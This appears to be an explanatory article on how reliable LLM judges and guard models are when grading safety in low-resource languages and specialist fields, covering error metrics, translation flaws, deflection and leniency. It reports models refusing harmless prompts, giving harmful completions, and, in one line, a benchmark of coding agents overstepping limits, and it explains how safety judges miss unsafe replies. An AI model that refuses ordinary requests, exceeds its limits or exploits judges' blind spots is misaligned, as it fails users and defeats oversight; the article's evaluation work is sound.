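# Reliability of LLM Judges in Low-Resource Languages and Specialist Domains

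## What LLM judges do and how their accuracy is described

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or ranks another model's outputs. For example, a company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can collect ten thousand replies and have a second model label each one safe or unsafe. Human reviewers would need weeks to do the same work. Developers use the resulting rates to compare models and make release decisions, so the judge's errors affect those decisions.

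Most of the evidence that judges work comes from English text on general topics. Error rates can change with the language or the subject, and the judge's output may not show it. For example, if a judge misses half of the unsafe replies in Yoruba, a West African language, the measured rate of unsafe replies will be lower than if it had found them all, making the replies seem safer than they are.

### From prompt to verdict

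Many judges are general-purpose models with no special training for grading, so the prompt has to define the task. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, divide the prompt into a role definition, an evaluation rubric and an output format. In their question-answering example, the model's role is to evaluate whether answers in a named language are correct. Under the rubric, it judges the answer against a given passage and ignores length. The output format is a short justification followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect". A program fills in the passage, question and answer, sends the prompt to the model and extracts the verdict. A safety judge works the same way, with a rubric that defines what counts as unsafe. Some judges give a grade, often from 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no.

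A judge can grade one response at a time or compare two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Grading single responses scales better, but the scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent result in only 65% of cases. To estimate how often responses are unsafe, a judge needs to grade them one at a time, because the worse of two responses may still be harmless.

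The prompt may also include a reference answer for the judge to compare the response with. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of candidate answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given a reference answer. GPT-4 had written those reference answers itself, in a separate step. The method therefore helped when GPT-4 could solve a problem but was misled by the candidates' mistakes. If the model does not know the answer, someone else has to supply the reference.

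A guard model has a narrower job than a prompted judge, which is to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers train it as a classifier, so its definition of "unsafe" comes largely from its training examples, whereas a prompted judge's comes from the rubric. One example is Llama Guard, built on Meta's Llama models. Operators use guard models as filters in live products, and evaluators use the same models to grade finished responses.

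### Where the practice came from

Researchers had tried grading with language models before Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its name. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on answers from six models to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%. The "over 80%" agreement reported in the paper's abstract became the usual justification for LLM judges, although the evaluation was in English and the paper, by its own account, "largely neglects safety".

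Low cost explains much of the spread of LLM judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges whose list prices in April 2026 ran from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process). If each verdict takes about 1,000 input tokens, a thousand verdicts cost at most five dollars, plus a little for the output. Physicians and bilingual reviewers charge far more, and for some languages a project may not find a qualified reviewer at all. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), automatic grading is most tempting where expert annotators are scarce. Judges are also hardest to check in those settings.

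### Low-resource languages and specialist domains

A low-resource language has little text and little labelled data available for training models. The usual classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. It counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

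| Class | Data available | Examples | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% |
| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% |
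| 5 | Much of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% |

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare Somali, which has about 18 million speakers and 5,500 Wikipedia articles, with Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers and 2 million articles.

The classes are a rough guide because they are based on the number of datasets, regardless of size, and predate the current generation of language models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource but notes that class 3 languages such as Indonesian and Thai already have substantial support in LLMs. Other studies define the term differently. A result for "low-resource languages" means little without a list of the languages tested, since a judge that works adequately in Indonesian may still fail in Fijian.

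A specialist domain is a field such as medicine, law or finance in which grading an answer takes expert knowledge. A careful lay reader with a good rubric can tell whether a reply is rude, but not whether a drug dose is safe for a patient with kidney failure. Grading in a specialist domain may also involve a low-resource language. Checking medical advice in Amharic, for example, takes someone who knows both the medicine and the language.

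### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge, evaluators compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts of qualified humans on the same responses. For a safe-or-unsafe judge the comparison fits in a two-by-two table. Here is an invented case with 1,000 responses:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Judge: safe** | 25 | 925 | 950 |
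| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe (25 of 50, or 50%). Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that the judge labels safe (925 of 950, or 97.4%). Prevalence is the true share of unsafe responses in the set (50 of 1,000, or 5%). For all three, the human labels count as the truth.

This judge flags 5% of the responses as unsafe, which is the true rate, but it misses half of the unsafe ones. The rate is correct only because the judge happens to make as many false alarms as misses, 25 of each. On another set of responses, the two numbers would probably differ.

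Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, hides such failures when unsafe responses are rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most responses are safe and it raises fewer false alarms on them. Judge A is the better choice for someone whose main worry is missed violations, since its sensitivity is 76% against 57%. Collot and colleagues also prefer Judge A, because it scores higher on Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which weights the two classes equally however rare one of them is.

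A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the kind of responses it evaluates, for example when they are in Zulu instead of English, so figures measured in one language cannot be assumed to hold in another. A change in the proportion of unsafe responses does not by itself affect either figure.

### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same content across runs, wordings or languages, and valid if its verdicts measure what its users say they measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with LLM judges, takes its definition of validity from the social sciences, where a measurement is valid if its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to a defined concept. A safety judge that reacts to alarming words, whatever the reply advises, is not valid by that standard, even if it reacts the same way every time. Consistency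 therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good, but it is easy to offer as proof because running a judge twice costs far less than collecting human labels.

A judge can be highly repeatable and still have a strong position bias. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, with agreement between runs of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias. Over pairs shown in both orders, it favored one position by 19 percentage points more than an even split.

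Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested validity more directly. They argue that a judge can be stable without being accurate. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the correct verdict, as human annotators confirmed. With their thresholds set for high stability, the judges kept the same verdict under 94.5% of the style edits but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that called for a new one. Agreement across languages does not establish validity either, because a judge can be uniformly wrong in all of them, as Fu and Liu point out.

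### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if each rater handed out labels at random while keeping to their own overall rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table of 1,000 responses above, the human and the judge agree on 950, so p_o is 0.95. Each calls 5% of responses unsafe. By chance they would both say "unsafe" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases and both say "safe" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

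If the human and the judge each call 500 responses unsafe and again agree on 950, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.90.

The gap between the kappas of 0.47 and 0.90 reflects a difference in the judges' quality as well as the effect of rare labels on kappa. The judge with a kappa of 0.47 catches half of the unsafe responses, while the one with 0.90 catches 95%. The third and fourth rows below isolate the effect of prevalence by holding sensitivity and specificity at 95%.

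| Judge | Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything safe | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Worked example | 5% | 95% | 0.47 | 50% | 97.4% |
| Accurate judge, few unsafe responses | 5% | 95% | 0.63 | 95% | 95% |
| Same accurate judge, even split | 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the accurate judge's kappa would be only 0.26.

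Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. It occurs often in work with LLM judges. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation. Its kappa was slightly below zero on two kinds that hardly ever occurred, despite high raw agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of summaries, although the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

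Researchers draw opposite conclusions about how well kappa handles unbalanced labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa because it copes well with them. Its three judges scored between 0.56 and 0.75 against the human consensus. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures because unbalanced labels can lower the latter. When most responses are safe, a judge that labels everything safe gets high raw agreement but a kappa of zero. However, kappa can't be compared fairly between sets with different proportions of unsafe responses, so a lower kappa in Swahili than in English may only reflect fewer unsafe responses in the Swahili set.

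Kappa can also be higher for the worse judge within a single set. Calculated from Collot and colleagues' counts, it is 0.38 for Judge A and 0.42 for Judge B, which misses more violations. They object to all agreement measures, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That holds when the human labels can be treated as the truth, but where qualified people often disagree, kappa between two humans is still a useful measure of how far to trust the labels.

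Published agreement figures also depend on which responses they cover. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 79–85% on the questions from Zheng and colleagues, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (either answer, or a tie) were used about equally, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out ties, but the kappa apparently includes them. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, within the reported range.

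Sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, matters most for a safety decision. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly passes; the rest, 2.6% in the worked example, are false alarms. Raw agreement predicts how often the judge's verdict will match a human's on a similar mix of responses. Kappa measures how far that agreement exceeds what would be expected by chance, given the two raters' overall rates. When harm is rare, sensitivity is the hardest of these measures to estimate precisely because it depends only on the unsafe responses. In the worked example, only 50 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, so each changed verdict among them moves sensitivity by two percentage points.

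## Defining the verdict and checking the test prompts

Sensitivity, specificity and kappa compare a judge with human labels on a given set of prompts and responses, but they don't show whether the prompts test what they were meant to test. In a Malay version of an English safety test, a request to forge handwriting became a request to "copy" it, a more neutral word. A judge that understood Malay perfectly would be right to pass a helpful reply, but the developer would learn nothing about how the model handles forgery. The prompts and label definitions therefore need to be checked before the judge is.

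The Malay prompt comes from *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a report on tests that government bodies from several countries ran on two models in ten languages. Prompts, like judges, need to measure what they are meant to measure, a property that researchers who study tests call construct validity. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, a high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. English benchmarks can have this problem too, but translation can also make a valid English benchmark invalid.

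### Translation errors

Errors are common even in languages that machine translation handles fairly well. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine translations of English exam, science and maths questions into official EU languages. They used language models to mark the errors, and 63% of the answers they analysed were to questions in which GPT-5.2 found at least one. The models being tested were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, after allowing for whether they could answer the English original. In one French item, the moral verdict "Wrong" became "Faux", which means factually false. In a Slovene maths problem, feet became metres, so the calculation no longer worked.

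These results are correlational, and GPT-5.2's error marks matched those of professional translators only moderately. The errors lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changed, which is reassuring for someone choosing between models. But a safety decision usually depends on the rate itself, such as whether fewer than 1% of replies are harmful.

A mistranslated prompt can skew a safety test in either direction. If "forge" becomes "copy", a helpful reply may be harmless, but a judge that works from the English original could still mark it unsafe. Another Malay prompt in the multinational exercise was meant to ask for the Spanish translation of the English word "Hello", but it said "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. A count of refusals would include that reply, although it has nothing to do with safety.

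Harmful prompts are also difficult to translate, because the translating model may soften them or refuse to translate them. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English benchmarks into 11 languages. In two of the seven, 978 of the 6,820 translations failed automatic checks the first time, and repeated attempts fixed all but four. An evaluator who drops the failed translations may end up with a milder test, because models are probably most likely to refuse the most harmful requests.

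A translation can pass the automatic checks and still be wrong. The checks cover problems such as missing text, and 1.2% of the items that Al Sahili and colleagues audited had passed while still in English. A second language model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as faithful, but Al Sahili and colleagues don't treat its ratings as proof. For a low-resource language, using one model to check another's translation raises the same doubt as using a model to judge the replies. Someone who reads both languages has to check the prompts, or at least a sample of them.

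### Names, local harms and laws

A prompt can also be flawed even when every word is correct. The guidelines for the multinational exercise told translators to leave proper names such as "Jane Smith" unchanged. Vij and colleagues list this as a limitation, because English names in a translated prompt mix languages and make the test less effective.

Writing foreign names in the local script doesn't always help. One Telugu prompt asked whether a named pupil at a Japanese high school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. The model garbled the pupil's name and the school's into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then declined to answer on privacy grounds. The refusal looks like a success even though the model had misread the question. Even a perfectly translated prompt would be a poor test of how the model treats minorities in Telugu-speaking parts of India.

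Translation can't add harms that the English benchmark never covered. In South Korea, many tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit under a system called *jeonse*, which fraudsters exploit. No translation of a general English prompt about fraud would produce a question about *jeonse*. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore has 25 harm categories specific to each of ten countries and 25 that all ten share. Native speakers chose among the candidates. The benchmark also tests for local taboos. For example, a model makes a mistake if it suggests chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death.

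The correct label for a prompt can depend on which country's law applies. In the Cantonese part of the multinational exercise, one prompt meant to test misuse of copyrighted work concerned the poet T.S. Eliot. The translator had written for readers in Hong Kong, but the evaluation used the legal and cultural perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and the Canadian copyright in his work, including *The Waste Land*, expired on 1 January 2016, so a model that reproduces the poem does not infringe copyright under Canadian law. A judge that kept the original label would wrongly mark a lawful reply as a violation and give credit for a needless refusal. In a country where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the original label would be correct until the end of 2035.

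The same thing can happen in any specialist domain where rules differ between countries. A question about buying a particular medicine without a prescription may be a request for help with a crime in one country and an ordinary question in another.

### Translated and adapted prompts in African languages

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, measured how much difference local adaptation makes. They took 100 harmful English prompts from an existing benchmark and produced two versions in each of seven languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. One version was a direct translation that kept the Western setting. For the other, native speakers first moved the English prompts to African settings, so a request about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. Translators then adapted the places and institutions again for each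 language.

Native speakers corrected the machine translations, taking about four to six minutes for a plain translation and seven to ten for an adapted one. At their rate of $0.50 per prompt, correcting 100 prompts costs $50 per language, which is little compared with the cost of basing a release decision on a faulty test.

The table gives averages calculated from Akinode and colleagues' results for nine models. It leaves out isiXhosa, for which one model had no results. A harmful completion is a reply that does what the harmful prompt asked. A deflection neither refuses nor complies.

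| Prompts | English: harmful completions | English: deflections | Six African languages: harmful completions | Six African languages: deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 5.8% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 9.8% |
| African setting | 17.0% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |

In the African languages, the adapted prompts drew harmful completions more often than the direct translations did, 20.5% compared with 15.3%. Akinode and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made only by translation underestimate the risk in real use. But in their English results, adaptation raised the rate by even more, from 5.8% to 17.0%, so much of the effect must come from the new content of the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the adapted prompts tend to be more detailed and are not equivalent to the originals.

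The comparison with English also depends on which version of the prompts an evaluator uses. The African languages had 9.5 points more harmful completions than English with the original setting, but only 3.5 points more with the African setting. Direct translations are suited to testing whether a model becomes less safe when only the language changes. To measure how often a model will help with harmful requests from users in Nigeria or Kenya, an evaluator needs prompts that those users might write. Comparing adapted Hausa prompts with the original English ones changes both the language and the setting, so an evaluator who wants to answer both questions also has to run the adapted prompts in English.

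*TukaBench* also has 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch, which gave results similar to those from the adapted prompts. They are weaker evidence about the effect of local content because the designers removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which would raise the rate of harmful completions in any language.

### Deflection

Evaluators often assume that a model faced with a harmful request will either refuse or comply. In a language it barely understands, it may do neither. It may answer a different question or produce text that makes no sense. Akinode and colleagues label such replies "deflected". Across 16 models and all three sets of prompts, the average results changed as follows between English and the six African languages:

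| Label | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Harmful completion | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

A scheme with only two labels must class deflections as either safe or unsafe. If they count as safe, the unsafe rate rises by 1.4 points and the models seem almost as safe in the African languages as in English. If anything other than a refusal counts as unsafe, the same replies show a large drop in safety.

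| Treatment of deflections | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in six African languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 15.8% | 17.2% | 1.4 points |
| Leave them out | 16.8% | 21.5% | 4.7 points |
| Count them as unsafe | 21.9% | 37.3% | 15.4 points |

The models refused harmful requests far less often but did not help with them much more often. The clearest case is GPT-3.5, whose refusals dropped from 56.3% in English to 17.8% while its deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Its harmful completions fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.1%, so a safe/unsafe scheme would show a small improvement.

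A verdict with only two labels can also rank languages in the wrong order. Native speakers labelled 250 replies in Igbo and 250 in Swahili from the same five models. They found harmful completions in 22.0% of the Igbo replies and 29.2% of the Swahili ones, which makes Igbo look safer. But the models refused only 26.8% of the time in Igbo, compared with 61.6% in Swahili, and just over half of the Igbo replies were deflections.

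A deflection does no immediate harm, but it is poor evidence of safety because a later model may understand the request. On the Amharic versions of the prompts written in Nigeria, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% of the time and gave harmful completions 13.1% of the time. For its successor, Grok-4.3, deflections fell to 27.4% but harmful completions rose to 18.4%. The newer model generally reduced both rates, so Amharic was an exception, but anyone who had counted Grok-3's deflections as safe would have been too confident about its successor.

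Choi and colleagues found something similar and called it "comprehension-masked safety". Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with fewer harmful completions tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of that correlation is built in, because a reply counted as irrelevant or incoherent can't also be counted as harmful. Better evidence is that four of the seven models with harmful rates below 35% gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals. The problem also occurs outside low-resource languages. A small French model was among those with the fewest harmful completions, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test.

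The instructions to *TukaBench*'s judge define a deflection as an "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive response", but a model can be evasive because it has understood the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts in English, which it presumably understood. The rates are also approximate, because the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers on only 65% of the replies they checked.

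Harmless prompts help to separate evasion from incomprehension. When Akinode and colleagues gave eight models harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, deflections averaged 12.6% in English and 27.9% in the six African languages. Caution may explain some of these deflections, since the models refused nearly half of the harmless English prompts. But there is no obvious reason for a model to be more evasive about a harmless question in Yoruba than in English, so most of the increase probably comes from poor comprehension. Researchers can also have the judge decide separately whether a reply is relevant, as Choi and colleagues did, so that an evasive answer that addresses the request gets a different label from gibberish.

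### What to write down before grading

An evaluator who decides how to treat deflections after seeing the results can choose whichever figure is more convenient. That decision belongs in writing before any grading, together with the claim, the population of prompts, the other labels and the jurisdiction. For an invented health assistant for Swahili speakers in Kenya, the record might look like this:

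| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The current version gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1% of its replies to health questions in Swahili. |
| Population of prompts | Questions that adults in Kenya ask, in everyday Swahili, including Swahili mixed with English. Kenyan clinicians write or check them, and the record lists every prompt the team dropped and why. |
| Labels | Dangerous, safe answer, refusal, evasive, irrelevant or incoherent. Each has a definition and examples in Swahili. |
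| Gibberish and mixed-language replies | Gibberish counts as "irrelevant or incoherent" and stays in the total. The team records the language of each reply and reports the results for each language separately. |
| Jurisdiction | Kenyan law and Kenyan treatment guidelines on a stated date. |

The test prompts should match how people write as well as what they ask. In the multinational exercise, the Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, but native speakers may well use informal Farsi with a chatbot, which differs substantially from the formal language.

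Annotators need rules for labeling borderline replies, especially those that give a warning followed by harmful detail. One Cantonese reply contained usable instructions for making fake videos of a public figure, along with a warning against doing so. The annotator followed the guidelines and marked it acceptable, but questioned whether that label was right.

The rule for labelling gibberish and irrelevant replies matters just as much. Vij and colleagues define an acceptable reply as both safe and relevant, yet the Telugu annotator marked many replies harmless because they were unrelated to the prompt. The participants added a "not applicable" label for such replies during the exercise.

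Evaluators need to record the language of each reply because it often differs from that of the prompt. One of the two models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, 42% entirely in Mandarin, and 7% in a mix of Cantonese and Mandarin. Correct grades on all these replies would show that a judge can grade English and Mandarin, but would provide almost no evidence that it can grade Cantonese.

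## Why judges make more errors in languages with little training data

Even with sound prompts and clear labels, a judge may misread a reply in Fijian that it would have graded correctly in English. The possible reasons for this distort the results in different ways. A judge that doesn't understand a reply may flag harmless content or miss harmful content, while one that grades unclear replies as harmless will mostly miss harmful ones.

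Few researchers have studied the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Only 33 of them covered multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those used only one judge model.

### Weak comprehension

A model learns a language mostly from text, so it tends to understand a language less well when its training data contains little of it. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested this indirectly by having 53 models translate English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. Three LLM judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On the 50 hardest sentences, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.88 for German, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian.

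The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite a tiny share, perhaps because it is an official EU language and so has a lot of carefully translated text. The translation scores probably understate how well the models read, because each model also had to write in the language, which a judge doesn't have to do.

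A judge that understands the words may still make errors if it lacks local knowledge. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of native speakers in ten Indian languages. Half of the prompts were about local culture, such as a Kannada question about why film actors become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. When GPT-4 scored replies one at a time, its agreement with the speakers (kappa) was 0.37 on health and finance prompts but 0.24 on cultural ones. The speakers agreed with one another almost equally well on both kinds (0.49 and 0.47), so people who knew the culture did not find the cultural replies much harder to grade.

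Weak comprehension would produce both false positives and false negatives, especially where one detail decides the label. A judge might recognise a refusal from its first few words but overlook a dangerous dose in the middle of a long answer.

### Inefficient tokenisation

Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary comes mostly from English text, words in other languages break into many small pieces. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) measured this for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Across the tokenisers tested, English words averaged 1.3 to 1.4 tokens, while Bashkir words averaged 2.9 to 7.8.

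Word length only partly explains why some languages need more tokens per word. The tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, split the average Bashkir word into 7.8 tokens and the average Turkish word into 3.6, although both languages build long words out of suffixes. Arabov and Khaybullina attribute the difference to the scarcity of Bashkir text. Script may also matter, since Bashkir uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Turkish uses the Latin one.

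Some other scripts need even more tokens. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer and Tigrinya took 10 to 13 times as many tokens per character as English with Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenisers, but at most 3.4 times as many with Google's. The extra tokens make judging more expensive, and long conversations may no longer fit into the judge's input.

There is much less evidence that inefficient tokenisation makes verdicts worse. Arabov and Khaybullina found that the model families with more efficient tokenisers did better on two tasks that involved sorting Bashkir news articles, but they could compare only three families, which also differed in size and training data. Burkert and colleagues say that tokeniser efficiency does not reflect how well a model understands a language. If inefficient tokenisation did affect judging, a judge would probably do worse on long replies than on short ones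 in the same language, but neither study tested that.

### Missed errors of language

A judge may follow the general meaning of a reply without noticing that the language is wrong. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether texts would sound right to a native speaker. They then shuffled 10% of the words in each text and asked again. On one of the three writing tasks, GPT-4 did not lower its score for any of the Chinese or Japanese texts. Hada and colleagues suggest that flexible word order in these languages might partly explain this. Both languages also have plenty of training data, so scarce data can't fully explain this kind of failure.

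Burkert and colleagues tested grammar in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences designed to fool language models, and the final set for each language had 50 correct sentences and 50 with an error. One Finnish example meant "We were supposed to go to Thailand" but had the wrong case ending on "Thailand". On average, the models caught 44% of the errors and accepted 54% of the correct sentences, which is no better than guessing. The sentences were extremely hard by design, so these averages are a poor guide to how well models judge ordinary text. The more informative result is that the models missed errors more often than they rejected correct sentences. Burkert and colleagues think this is partly because native speakers often make the same mistakes, so the training text contains many of them.

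LLM judges may also give replies in the wrong language scores that are too high. In the Bashkir study, only 27% of the tokens that GPT-2 medium produced were Bashkir, and most of the rest were English. Native speakers scored GPT-2 medium's language correctness at 1.70 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for YandexGPT. The LLM judges scored the two models at 2.16 and 2.56, a much smaller difference. Close varieties such as Cantonese and Mandarin are presumably harder to tell apart than Bashkir and English.

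This weakness matters for safety evaluations even when grammar isn't graded. A judge that can't tell broken Bashkir from good Bashkir will have trouble telling gibberish from a real answer. It would apply labels such as "irrelevant or incoherent" too rarely and count some meaningless replies as safe answers.

### Squeezed scores

The Bashkir study also shows judges giving similar scores to texts of very different quality. The judges were three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the table gives their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

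| Model that wrote the texts | Grammar: judges | Grammar: speakers | Language correctness: judges | Language correctness: speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

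The LLM judges' average scores for language correctness span half a point, while the speakers' span more than two points. The judges rank GPT-2 base first, but the speakers rank it fifth.

The judges' narrow range of scores becomes a problem when someone sets a pass mark. If a model needed a 3 for language correctness, the speakers would pass three models and the judges would pass none. If it needed only a 2, the judges would pass all six, including GPT-2 medium.

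The narrow spread of average scores may be a symptom of poor comprehension and not a separate cause of error. If a judge's scores depend little on the text, every model's average will be close to the same value. In nearly half of the pairwise comparisons, neither text came out ahead, which also suggests that the judges often couldn't tell good Bashkir from bad.

### Leniency when unsure

Leniency is the most worrying of these patterns for a safety evaluation because it lowers sensitivity. Hada and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of three native speakers per text on more than 7,000 texts in English and eight other languages. The scale for most criteria ran from 0 to 2, and GPT-4 usually gave the top score, even when the speakers disagreed with one another or gave lower scores. The speakers disagreed on 26% of the texts in Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, and GPT-4 almost never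 gave those texts a 0 or a 1.

Hada and colleagues' study provides limited evidence about low-resource languages. All nine of its languages are in classes 4 and 5 of Joshi and colleagues' classification, the two with the most data. Most of the texts were good, so a high score was usually right, and Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement came from GPT-4's habit of scoring high. The speakers found essentially no offensive or harmful content, so the near-perfect agreement on that criterion isn't evidence that GPT-4 would have caught any. It is also unclear what score a judge should give when people disagree. The texts came from an application that ran on GPT-4, so the judge may have been favouring its own writing.

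The Indian results extend the pattern to languages with less training data. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave higher scores than the speakers did and often failed to notice made-up facts. When the speakers had marked both replies in a pair as containing them, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the speakers. Picking a winner can be correct, because one bad reply can be better than another. But Watts and colleagues also found in individual cases that confident falsehoods were more likely to mislead GPT-4.

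In Bashkir, the judges overrated the grammar of five models by 0.7 to 1 point but underrated the language correctness of the three best models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will be too lenient in a new language, or correct its scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

### The same answers in 25 languages

Any of these mechanisms would sometimes change a judge's verdict when only the language changes. Fu and Liu tested this with five datasets that each contain the same items in several languages, 25 in total. The tasks were reading questions, maths problems, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) and Aya Expanse (32 billion), which was built for multilingual use. Each judge graded the same answer in every available language, first as correct or incorrect and then on a scale from 1 to 5.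 The instructions were always in English.

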